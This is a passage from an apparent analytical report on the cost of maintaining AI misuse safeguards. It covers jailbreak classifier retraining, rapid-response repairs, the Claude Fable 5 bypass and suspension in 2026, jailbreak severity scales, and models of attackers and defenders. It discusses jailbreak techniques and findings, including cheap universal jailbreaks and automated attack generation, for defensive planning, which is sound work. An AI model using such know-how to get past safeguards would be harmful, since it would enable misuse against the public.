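| One week | Monthly | Classifier | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| One week | Every two months | Classifier | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Every two months | People | 0.3% | 0.4% |

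After a month of human labelling, the classifier could be kept up to date by retraining it each week on its own labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version correctly labelled most of the following week's attacks. After only a week of human labelling, the classifier made more mistakes, and each new version was trained on them. Retraining it every two months on its own labels was no better than not retraining it, but retraining it on human labels on the same schedule worked almost perfectly.

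The study's collection grew by about 540 prompts a week, including about 90 jailbreaks. Labelling all 540 would take one person about nine hours at a minute each. Piet and colleagues think labelling all of a real service's traffic by hand is infeasible, but a developer could label a sample.

Some ways of saving money made the classifier miss more jailbreaks. When the researchers retrained it each week on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% when they used all the data and 2.0% when they never retrained it. They also tested a cheaper design that trains only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, similar to the linear probes that Anthropic and Google use. This version missed 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% when retrained on its own labels and 0.1% when retrained on human labels. A developer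 that saves computation with a simpler classifier may therefore have to spend more on labelling.

Retraining less often can save computation without this kind of loss. Each retraining used all the data collected so far, so each round took more computation than the one before. Over 40 weeks, weekly retraining means processing 1 + 2 + … + 40, or 820, weeks' worth of data, while retraining every four weeks means processing 4 + 8 + … + 40, or 220. In the final month of the study, classifiers that had started with a month of human labels missed 0.3% of jailbreaks whether they retrained weekly or monthly. For those classifiers, the monthly schedule would have saved almost three-quarters of the training computation with no measurable increase in missed jailbreaks.

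The weekly routine failed, however, when attacks changed abruptly. The researchers tested two automated attack methods that were not in their collection. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, the retrained classifier caught only 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. It takes prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer, swaps in ten other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers those too. Because it tests what a prompt does, it needs no examples of the attack, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months. On the main collection it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new threats for people to examine.

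These results probably understate how fast a deployed classifier weakens, because the study assumes that attackers either don't know about the classifier or don't try to beat it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the models' own refusals, and the classifier did not yet exist. The collection also leaves out attacks that span several messages, which could change at a different pace.

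### How many new examples a repair needs

Retraining on a schedule works when attacks change gradually. When an unfamiliar attack appears, the developer needs examples of it, and *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a few may be enough. The researchers took one successful example of each of six types of attack, used a language model to write up to 1,000 variations per type, and retrained a classifier on them. Averaged over three guarded models, attacks of the same types became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Altered versions that the classifier had not seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed, and refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

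Much of the improvement came from the generated variations. Across the original and altered attacks, the average success rate was about 12% when the researchers retrained only on the single examples and about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. Generating more variations takes computation, which usually costs less than finding more real attacks.

The method still depends on catching the first example. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. They also warn that rapid repair may not be enough where a single answer can cause serious harm. Their altered attacks came from a list drawn up in advance, so nobody was attacking the new classifier, a weakness the test shares with Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment. Such a repair should last a fairly long time against people who copy and adjust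 known jailbreaks, but how long it lasts against people who invent new ones depends on how often they succeed.

### Telling the causes of weakening apart

A safeguard can become less effective because attackers find new methods, ordinary users change what they ask, or the developer starts using it with a new model. These causes require different kinds of upkeep, so a developer needs to know which one applies.

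New attacks are the most obvious reason safeguards lose effectiveness, and they also make old test results out of date. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep growing more complex. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke even some of the best defences of the time within hours of their release. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

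If a machine can do the searching, the number of hours a human expert needed in 2025 no longer indicates how much effort an attack takes, even if the safeguard has not changed. A published result should therefore state the test date and which tools the testers had, and a developer should repeat the test when much better tools appear. The clearest way to measure how fast results go out of date would be to keep an old version of a safeguard and attack it again each year with the latest tools.

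A change in traffic can weaken a safeguard even without new attacks. Google's probe for Gemini wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of difficult security questions. If those security questions grew from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic, and the rest was ordinary coding, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged would rise from 0.76% to 1.0%, even though the probe hadn't changed. If the developer responded by making the probe less sensitive, it would miss more attacks.

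The rules for what to block can change along with the traffic. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt that is harmful in February is still harmful in December. That is reasonable for most of their collection, but less so for cybersecurity, where Anthropic decides what to block partly based on what other available models can already do. When a developer revises such a rule, some of its old training examples have the wrong label, and retraining on them more often won't help.

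A safeguard that worked for one model can also fail on a newer one. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its defences don't improve too, because it may follow a conversation that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. Linear probes need refitting for each new model, whether or not it is more capable. Refusal training is part of the model itself, and Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest attacks. A separate classifier can cover the gap because the developer can update it much more often.

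A developer can find out why a safeguard has become less effective by keeping a dated archive of attacks and harmless requests, along with the previous model, and changing one thing at a time in tests. If the old classifier on the old model catches last year's attacks but misses this year's, new attacks are the problem, and the classifier needs examples of them. If it flags more of this year's harmless requests than last year's, the traffic has changed, and the developer needs fresh harmless examples and perhaps a new threshold. If last year's attacks succeed only on the new model, the developer needs to refit the safeguards to that model or replace them with stronger ones. The archive will have gaps where business customers don't let the developer keep their data, so it may miss changes in the kind of professional work that is hardest to classify.

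## Deciding which bypasses to repair, and how fast

When someone finds a way past a safeguard, the developer has to decide whether the bypass matters, how quickly to close it and whether to keep the model on sale in the meantime. Treating every bypass as an emergency would take skilled staff away from other work, and some of the repairs would block more honest users. In June 2026, a disagreement over a single bypass had serious consequences for Anthropic and the US government.

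### From report to retest

A report of a bypass can come from the developer's own monitoring, a paid tester or a stranger, and someone has to be available to read it. Since the dispute over its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic has invited reports through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws to companies. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

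Staff then try to reproduce the bypass many times, because a single success may have been luck. They change the request to find out what other requests the method works on. They should also give the same task to older models and competitors' models, because a bypass matters less if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. They then use the results to rate the bypass's severity.

If the bypass is serious, the developer may need to restrict access before a proper repair is ready. It can suspend the accounts that used the method, withdraw one feature or take the whole model offline. It can also make a classifier more sensitive, which takes no retraining but causes more wrongful refusals. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of bypass, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

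For a lasting repair, the developer retrains a classifier or adds a new one. Before release, it should test the result on the reported method, on variations of it and on its archive of older attacks, in case the new training has undone an earlier repair. It also needs to test harmless requests that resemble the blocked ones, since a hurried repair is most likely to block those by mistake. After release, testers who know about the change should attack the system again.

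### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model.

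Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology abroad. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

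In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the export regulations don't control remote access. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

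Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. But if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once, although monitoring might well notice the failed attempts. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report, so a budget holder can't use it to judge how well the classifier handles a different one.

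Later outside testing is somewhat reassuring on that point. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and estimates that developing one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

### What Anthropic and the officials disagreed about

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic named could do the same. Anthropic classed the behaviour as a borderline case that its classifiers blocked only out of caution.

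Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, took a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings, because the researchers had used the model much as an ordinary defender would. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

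The officials were worried about the model as well as the particular flaws. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats, because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is worrying even if the first person to exploit it finds nothing important, because someone else may use it to reach abilities no other model has. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated, had moved to fix it or pause access.

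Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the same method could have found in harder targets, which the officials had reason to fear. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement carries some weight because it belongs to the department that imposed the controls, although the description comes from Anthropic's announcement.

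The officials' complaint about Anthropic's attitude is harder to assess, because both accounts of that Friday come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic could not have reproduced the bypass, let alone repaired it, if it had only 90 minutes and no details. But if officials had spent the morning describing the problem, Anthropic could at least have made its classifiers more sensitive while it investigated.

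Officials wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent, which security experts told Wired was impossible. Test results support the experts, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested. The government lifted its export controls without holding Anthropic to that standard, after the company added a new safeguard. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this safeguard as a single safety filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt notice of significant bypasses.

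### What the episode cost

Users went without Fable 5 for more than 18 days. Anthropic hasn't put a price on this, but we can get a sense of scale from the invented developer in the earlier worked example, which answers 10 billion requests a year and loses $0.05 on each one it fails to answer. An 18-day suspension would stop about 493 million requests and cost the developer about $25 million, roughly a hundred times its yearly loss from a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%. If older models could answer nine in ten of those requests equally well, the loss would fall to about $2.5 million.

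The engineering time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff had to review Amazon's evidence, repeat the tests on other models, and train and check the new classifier. Reuters reported that technical staff also met officials almost daily in the first days. In its 2025 experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier in less than an hour, so most of the 18 days probably went on investigation, testing and negotiation. Faster training alone would therefore do little to shorten the next suspension.

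The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. For the invented developer, each increase of 0.01 percentage points would block another million harmless requests a year.

Security professionals already had more to lose than most users. Anthropic explains in its later post on Fable 5's safeguards that it aims to block penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, until it can better limit such work to people it can trust. A request from a firm with permission can look identical to one from a criminal, so even a more accurate classifier couldn't always tell them apart without information about who is asking. Moussouris argued that defenders need this sort of help from every AI model to keep up with attackers. A cautious repair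 therefore also harms people whose software stays vulnerable for longer.

Suspending the model would cost the invented developer about $1.4 million a day. By that measure, a suspension is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much expected harm each day, such as a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a $1.4 billion disaster. Harm that attackers could do just as easily with another model doesn't count, because the suspension wouldn't prevent it. This is why what a bypass adds to an attacker's existing options is central to both severity scales that followed the dispute.

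### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after working on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers score a bypass on four points and add the results:

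- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of attack or target the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

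If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and rate the bypass CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. The reviewers can't go below it, but they can choose a higher level if, for instance, no repair is likely soon or the bypass is more dangerous in combination with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the bypass would have received a high rating. A bypass that led a model to the same flaw today would get zero, because every security scanner already detects it. Developers should therefore date each rating and rate unrepaired bypasses again as other tools improve.

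Based on Anthropic's own findings, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute and included the comparison with public tools that it had used in its own defence, so officials might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring. The comparison still makes sense for deciding what to repair first, because closing a bypass does little good if attackers can get the same help from those tools.

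Rating a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do has an awkward result when a competitor's safeguards are weak. FAR.AI's testers needed only $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain they tested. If Grok 4.5 could do some dangerous task as well as Fable 5, a bypass that got Fable 5 to do it would add little and so get a low rating, however dangerous the task was. Each developer could then point to the other as a reason not to hurry its repairs.

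### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to help organisations identify the most serious bypasses of cyber safeguards and repair those first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

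The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a bypass is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. Reviewers combine the scores into a rating from low to critical.

Suppose, for example, that a paid tester finds a method that gets a model to look for weak points in hotels' booking systems. Other tools can do this, but they are slower and miss more. The method works on any hotel's system but is useless for anything else. The user has to keep correcting the model, which takes some skill. The tester found the method in three weeks using an ordinary account, and has told only the developer.

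| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort | 1 |
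| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

The scores add up to 5 out of 12, though another reviewer might reasonably choose different middle scores. If the tester published the method, the score for ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the total to 7. The developer would then have good reason to move the repair up its list.

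If another company released a model that did the same job for anyone who asked, the capability gain would fall to 0. The Forum treats this as the most important score and uses it to limit how far the other three can move the final rating, so the bypass would no longer be a priority under the framework. The Forum stresses that a bypass with a score of 0 can still do harm. The developer should still deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

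Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. A developer could therefore use either to rank its repairs, but would need to say which, because their scales differ. Two companies could also give the same bypass different scores. The best check would be to have several teams rate the same bypasses independently and compare the results before anyone ties a repair deadline to a rating.

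### How long bypasses stay open

The time a repair takes determines how often attackers have a working bypass. If *n* independent bypasses appear at random each year and each stays open for *d* days, the average number open at once is:

*m* = *n* × *d* ÷ 365

The chance that at least one is open on a given day is:

1 − *e*^(−*m*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and *e*^(−*m*) is the chance that none is open.

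Suppose 12 bypasses appear in a year and each stays open for 10 days. On average, 0.33 are open at once, and at least one is open about 28% of the time, or about 102 days a year. If the developer closes each one in 5 days, that falls to about 15%, or 55 days a year. Halving the number of bypasses would have the same effect, but a developer has more control over how fast it closes bypasses than over how often attackers find them.

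Bypasses may also arrive in clusters, for instance just after a launch. The average number open would stay at 0.33, but fewer days would have an open bypass, and on some of those days attackers could choose from several.

Severity ratings let a developer reduce the danger without working faster overall. Suppose 2 of the 12 bypasses are serious. If every repair takes 10 days, there is about a 5% chance that a serious bypass is open on a given day. If staff repair the serious ones in 2 days and the other 10 in 11.6 days, the average is still 10 days, but that chance falls to about 1%.

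These calculations count a bypass as open from the day an attacker could first use it, which may be well before the developer hears of it. If attackers have each method for 20 days before anyone reports it and the repair takes another 10, each bypass is open for 30 days, and the chance that at least one is open on a given day is about 63%. Cutting the repair to 5 days lowers that chance to 56%, while hearing about each bypass 10 days sooner lowers it to 48%. In this example, a reporting channel that brought reports in 10 days sooner would help more than the faster repair. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find.

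Twelve a year may also be far too few for some systems. One researcher who co-wrote the article had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a model had 100 at once and staff closed one every 5 days, the last would stay open for 500 days. A developer in that position would do better to spend a month on a repair that stops a whole family of methods than to close six more jailbreaks one by one.

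## Estimating the yearly bill when attackers adapt

A yearly budget for upkeep has five parts: computation, wrongful refusals, standing staff, repairs and outside testing. Written as a sum, it is:

*B* = *C* + *W* + (*s* × *p*) + (*n* × *u*) + *T*

*C* is the cost of the safeguards' computation and *W* is the loss from wrongful refusals. The developer employs *s* people at a yearly cost of *p* each, makes *n* repairs at a cost of *u* each, and pays outside testers *T*. A developer can forecast *C* fairly well because it depends mostly on ordinary traffic, but *n* depends on what attackers will do next year.

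No leading developer appears to publish a budget for its safeguards. The closest figures are OpenAI's (up to 16% of compute) and Amodei's (close to 5% of inference costs), but neither includes staff or repairs.

| Part of the bill | What is public | What an outsider must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Overheads for a few systems | The developer's inference bill |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusal rates, measured in different ways | The loss from each refusal |
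| Standing staff | Occasional remarks about teams growing | Headcount and pay |
| Repairs | Accounts of single cases, such as Claude Fable 5 | How many a year, and the cost of each |
| Outside testing | Bounty rewards and some totals of hours | Contract prices |

### An illustrative budget

The invented developer from the earlier worked example spends $500 million a year on inference and answers 10 billion requests. Suppose it employs 40 people on safeguards at $500,000 each, including overheads, and makes 12 repairs a year at $400,000 each. All four staffing and repair numbers are guesses. At that rate of pay, $400,000 pays for slightly less than a month's work from ten people.

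The 40 staff review flagged conversations, handle appeals and refit the safeguards to new models. The repair money pays for people borrowed from other teams and for extra testing. If the 40 staff did the repairs in their normal hours, the developer would be counting the same work twice and would need to subtract $4.8 million from the total.

| Part of the bill | Efficient classifiers | 2025 classifiers |
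|---|---|---|
| Computation and wrongful refusals | $5.25 million | $120.4 million |
| 40 staff | $20 million | $20 million |
| 12 repairs | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Total without outside testing | about $30 million | about $145 million |
| Share spent on people and repairs | 83% | 17% |

Upkeep therefore remains expensive even when computation is cheap. More efficient classifiers cut the computation bill by 96%, but the developer still pays $24.8 million for people and repairs. Eliminating the remaining computation cost would reduce the total by only another sixth.

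Both totals are too low because they leave out outside testing. OpenAI reports about 5,000 hours of it for its biological safeguards. Buying that much at an assumed $200 an hour would add $1 million. That wouldn't change either total much, but a developer that wanted the same amount of testing in several domains after every launch could spend several times as much.

Labour costs are a much heavier burden for a small company. A developer with an inference bill of $10 million would pay about $100,000 a year for efficient classifiers. If it needed the same team and the same number of repairs, they would cost two and a half times its inference bill. Even a team of ten would cost half that bill.

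### Changing the guesses

| Staff | Repairs a year | Total with efficient classifiers | Total with 2025 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | $20 million | $135 million |
| 40 | 4 | $27 million | $142 million |
| 40 | 12 | $30 million | $145 million |
| 40 | 52 | $46 million | $161 million |
| 80 | 12 | $50 million | $165 million |
| 80 | 52 | $66 million | $181 million |

With efficient classifiers, team size affects the yearly bill more than anything else in the table. Doubling the team adds $20 million, as much as increasing repairs from 12 a year to 62.

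That result depends on repairs staying fairly cheap. If attackers found 12 methods that each forced a $4 million redesign, the redesigns would cost $48 million, almost twice the rest of the bill. A developer should therefore record how many repairs it makes and what each one costs. After a year, it could replace two of the weakest guesses in the budget with its own figures.

One repair can block a whole family of jailbreak methods, and a developer that rates bypasses by severity will leave some minor ones unrepaired. Twelve repairs a year is therefore plausible, even though testers have found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in some models. The number of repairs is partly a policy choice, so a developer can easily cut it when money is short without anyone outside noticing.

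### When attackers respond to costs

The budget so far assumes that the developer's safeguards don't affect whether people attack. But attacks take money and effort, and a safeguard can make them not worthwhile. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models this as a game between an attacker and the owner of an image classifier. The attacker makes barely visible changes to pictures so that the classifier mislabels them.

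Each side's payoff is its total reward minus two kinds of cost. Initial costs don't depend on how many pictures there are. For the attacker they include studying the target and building a copy to practise on, and for the owner they include collecting data and training the classifier. Ongoing costs rise with every picture and are mostly computation. Given a particular classifier, it pays to attack when the chance of success is greater than:

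(*O* + *F*) ÷ (*G* + *F*)

*O* is the ongoing cost of an attempt, *F* is the penalty for failing and *G* is the gain from succeeding. Suppose a jailbreak attempt takes $1 of effort, success is worth $10,000 and failure has no penalty. The attacker should then try whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. If every failure leads to a ban, and a new account costs $50, the chance has to be above about 1 in 200. Account monitoring can therefore discourage attacks even if the classifier is no harder to fool. Samsinger and colleagues think the penalty is close to zero in practice because few attackers are punished, so a rational attacker will nearly always attack.

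The owner's choice is harder, because defences make the classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs. One well-known defence reduced that accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the defended classifier gets more photographs right overall than the undefended one only if attackers have altered more than about 17% of them. They think the real share could be as low as 1%. If so, the owner might do better without the defence, even against someone who attacks at every opportunity.

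The same reasoning doesn't rule out safeguards for chatbots, even though seriously harmful requests are probably much rarer than 1%. Samsinger and colleagues assume that all mistakes are equally bad, whether or not an attacker caused them, but helping someone make a weapon is far worse than refusing to help a chemistry student.

Suppose one request in a million is seriously harmful and the safeguards stop 90% of those. Our developer then stops 9,000 harmful requests a year, at a cost of about $3,300 each with efficient classifiers or $16,000 each with the 2025 ones. Most of those requests would have caused no harm, so the value of stopping them depends on the few that would have. Preventing one $30 million disaster would cover a year's cost of the efficient classifiers.

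The game also doesn't capture the effect of repairs, because both sides choose once, at the same time, and the attacker pays the same initial costs whatever happens next. In practice, a repair forces an attacker to pay those costs again. If a jailbreak costs *I* to develop and earns *g* a day, it is worth developing only if it will last longer than *I* ÷ *g* days. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably cost more than $14,000. Assuming it earns $500 a day, a $14,000 method has to last 28 days to break even, so a developer that reliably closed bypasses within four weeks would make it a bad investment. At that rate, the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 would pay for itself in under three hours. This reasoning applies to people who sell access or steal money, but much less to someone who needs a method only once and doesn't care about profit.

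Adaptation can also push the developer's ongoing costs back up. Samsinger and colleagues mention defences that classify each input many times with random variations, which raises the cost by orders of magnitude. If new attacks forced our developer to check every request ten times, its computation bill would rise from $5 million to $50 million.

### Waiting to see where attacks come

A developer that can repair its safeguards doesn't have to predict every attack. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a repeated contest of this kind. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to protect against. The attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can block it in the next round. The attacker knows exactly what each attack costs, while the defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of the cost of each attack.

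It can be sensible to wait for an attack before closing a route around a safeguard. Suppose there are ten such routes and closing each one costs $400,000. Only two are cheap enough for attackers to profit from, but the developer doesn't know which. An attack does $500,000 of damage in a quarter, after which the developer closes the route.

If the developer closes all ten routes at launch, it pays $4 million and suffers no attacks. If it waits, it loses $500,000 in the first quarter and spends $400,000 on a repair, then loses and spends the same amounts in the second. By the third quarter, the remaining routes cost attackers more than they could gain, so the attacks stop. Waiting costs $1.8 million in total, less than half the cost of closing all ten at launch.

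With *N* possible routes, *k* profitable ones, a repair cost of *c* and damage of *L* from each attack, waiting is cheaper when:

*L* < *c* × (*N* ÷ *k* − 1)

In this case the limit is $1.6 million. If each attack did $10 million of damage, waiting would cost $20.8 million, while closing everything would still cost $4 million. A developer can reasonably wait and see with bypasses that yield low-grade hacking advice, but it should pay in advance to close those that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

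In the same case, a developer that knew which two routes mattered could close them for $800,000 before anyone attacked. That is $1 million less than the cost of waiting, so tests that would find both are worth up to $1 million. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work before release, which it models as reducing the defender's uncertainty and raising the attacker's costs.

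In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender faces 25 threats to an asset worth $1 million and loses $25,000 to each successful attack. The cheapest attack should cost the attacker about $15,000, and each of the others about $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares a defender that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if all at the start | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
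|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the defender that can wait is attacked two and a half times as often as the defender with only one chance, but gets a better return on its security spending (52.8% compared with 31.2%). At high uncertainty, the defender with only one chance gives up because it can't tell where to spend its money. Defending is then worthwhile only if the defender can respond later. Böhme and Moore also find that when defences need a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them early.

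They count only the defender's own losses, and they warn that the public costs of insecurity may justify government action. Those public costs matter a great deal for misuse. Suppose that, in the small case above, each attack also did $5 million of damage to other people. Waiting would still cost the developer $1.8 million, but the total cost to everyone would be $11.8 million, so a developer that counted only its own losses would wait when it shouldn't.

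Another model seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a strategic attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard method for deciding how much to spend on security. With this change, the defender's best level of spending is generally substantially higher, and it can jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes.

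The two results are compatible, because a developer can spend more over the year while committing less of it on the first day, by keeping a reserve. Our developer might set aside another $4.8 million, enough to double its repairs, and decide where to use it once attacks arrive. It would also need staff free to do the work, since even with the money it couldn't quickly hire or train someone who understands the classifiers.

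### What older security fields suggest

Nobody publishes a safeguards budget, but one could borrow an estimate from a field with a longer history. Payment-card fraud may be the closest precedent in its pattern of attack. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had expected, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. According to Böhme and Moore, the banks hadn't foreseen how quickly fraudsters would change tactics, and losses from purchases without the card far exceeded the forecast. Many banks then started giving customers card readers for online payments.

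A developer that strengthens its biological safeguards should likewise expect some attackers to try other domains or other companies' models. But AI misuse is harder to measure than bank fraud. Banks know roughly how much they lose to fraud because customers notice missing money and complain. Someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot won't report it, and the number of known bypasses may fall simply because the developer has stopped finding them.

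Spam filtering is more like the screening of conversations, because a classifier reads everything and senders keep changing their messages to get past it. Samsinger and colleagues note that researchers were modelling this contest as a game by 2004. Spam filtering would be a reasonable guide to how much computation is needed, which rises with traffic, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the classifier must be. A filter that lets through one junk message in a hundred is still very useful, while letting through one weapons recipe in a hundred could be disastrous. Recipients also give spam filters free training data by marking junk messages, whereas AI developers have to find most jailbreaks themselves or pay someone to do it.

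Böhme and Moore describe how spammers and people who run fraudulent websites also concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers, then move on when a provider cleans up or shuts down. One provider's extra effort can therefore push some of the abuse to other providers. The same risk arises when one AI developer tightens its safeguards and others don't.

Antivirus updates offer a model for routine repairs. The seller gets a sample of a new virus, writes a rule that detects it and sends that rule to every customer. In the Rapid Response experiments, researchers did much the same when they retrained a classifier on variations of a single jailbreak. By this analogy, a developer should expect many cheap repairs. At $4,000 each, 1,200 repairs a year would cost $4.8 million, the same as our developer spends on 12. But an antivirus company can often collect samples from infected machines,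 while the evidence of a jailbreak is in conversations that a developer may have agreed not to keep. A new detection rule can also block a virus without anyone having to check whether the file's owner is a licensed security tester.

Companies often estimate software maintenance as a share of what the software cost to build. This method suits refitting safeguards to each new model, which resembles keeping a program working when the operating system changes. It would badly underestimate the rest of the work, because attackers look for ways around each fix, which doesn't happen with ordinary bugs. In the earlier worked example, the research behind efficient classifiers cost $5 million. A company that set aside a fifth of that each year would budget $1 million, while our developer spends nearly 25 times as much on people and repairs.

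A developer can't copy a total from any of these fields, but it can use them to check the separate parts of its own estimate. For instance, a developer that budgets nothing for attacks that move to a new domain is making the same mistake as the banks.

### Whether automation lowers the bill

Developers can already automate much of the work of finding and closing bypasses. A language model can generate variations on a known attack, and Anthropic has retrained a classifier in well under an hour. But the UK AI Security Institute has built an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and attackers could build something similar.

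Automation's effect on total repair costs depends on whether the number of bypasses rises faster than the cost of closing each one falls. If automation cuts the cost of a repair from $400,000 to $100,000 but increases the number of bypasses from 12 to 48, our developer still pays $4.8 million. If the number rises to 100, the developer pays $10 million.

Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can test in private, switch off one layer to examine another, and repeat the tests before every launch. An attacker has to send requests through a service that the developer monitors, and a program that sent hundreds of thousands of them from ordinary accounts should trigger many flags. Böhme and Moore's model also suggests that defenders gain more than attackers do from better searching, because the attackers in it already know the cheapest way in.

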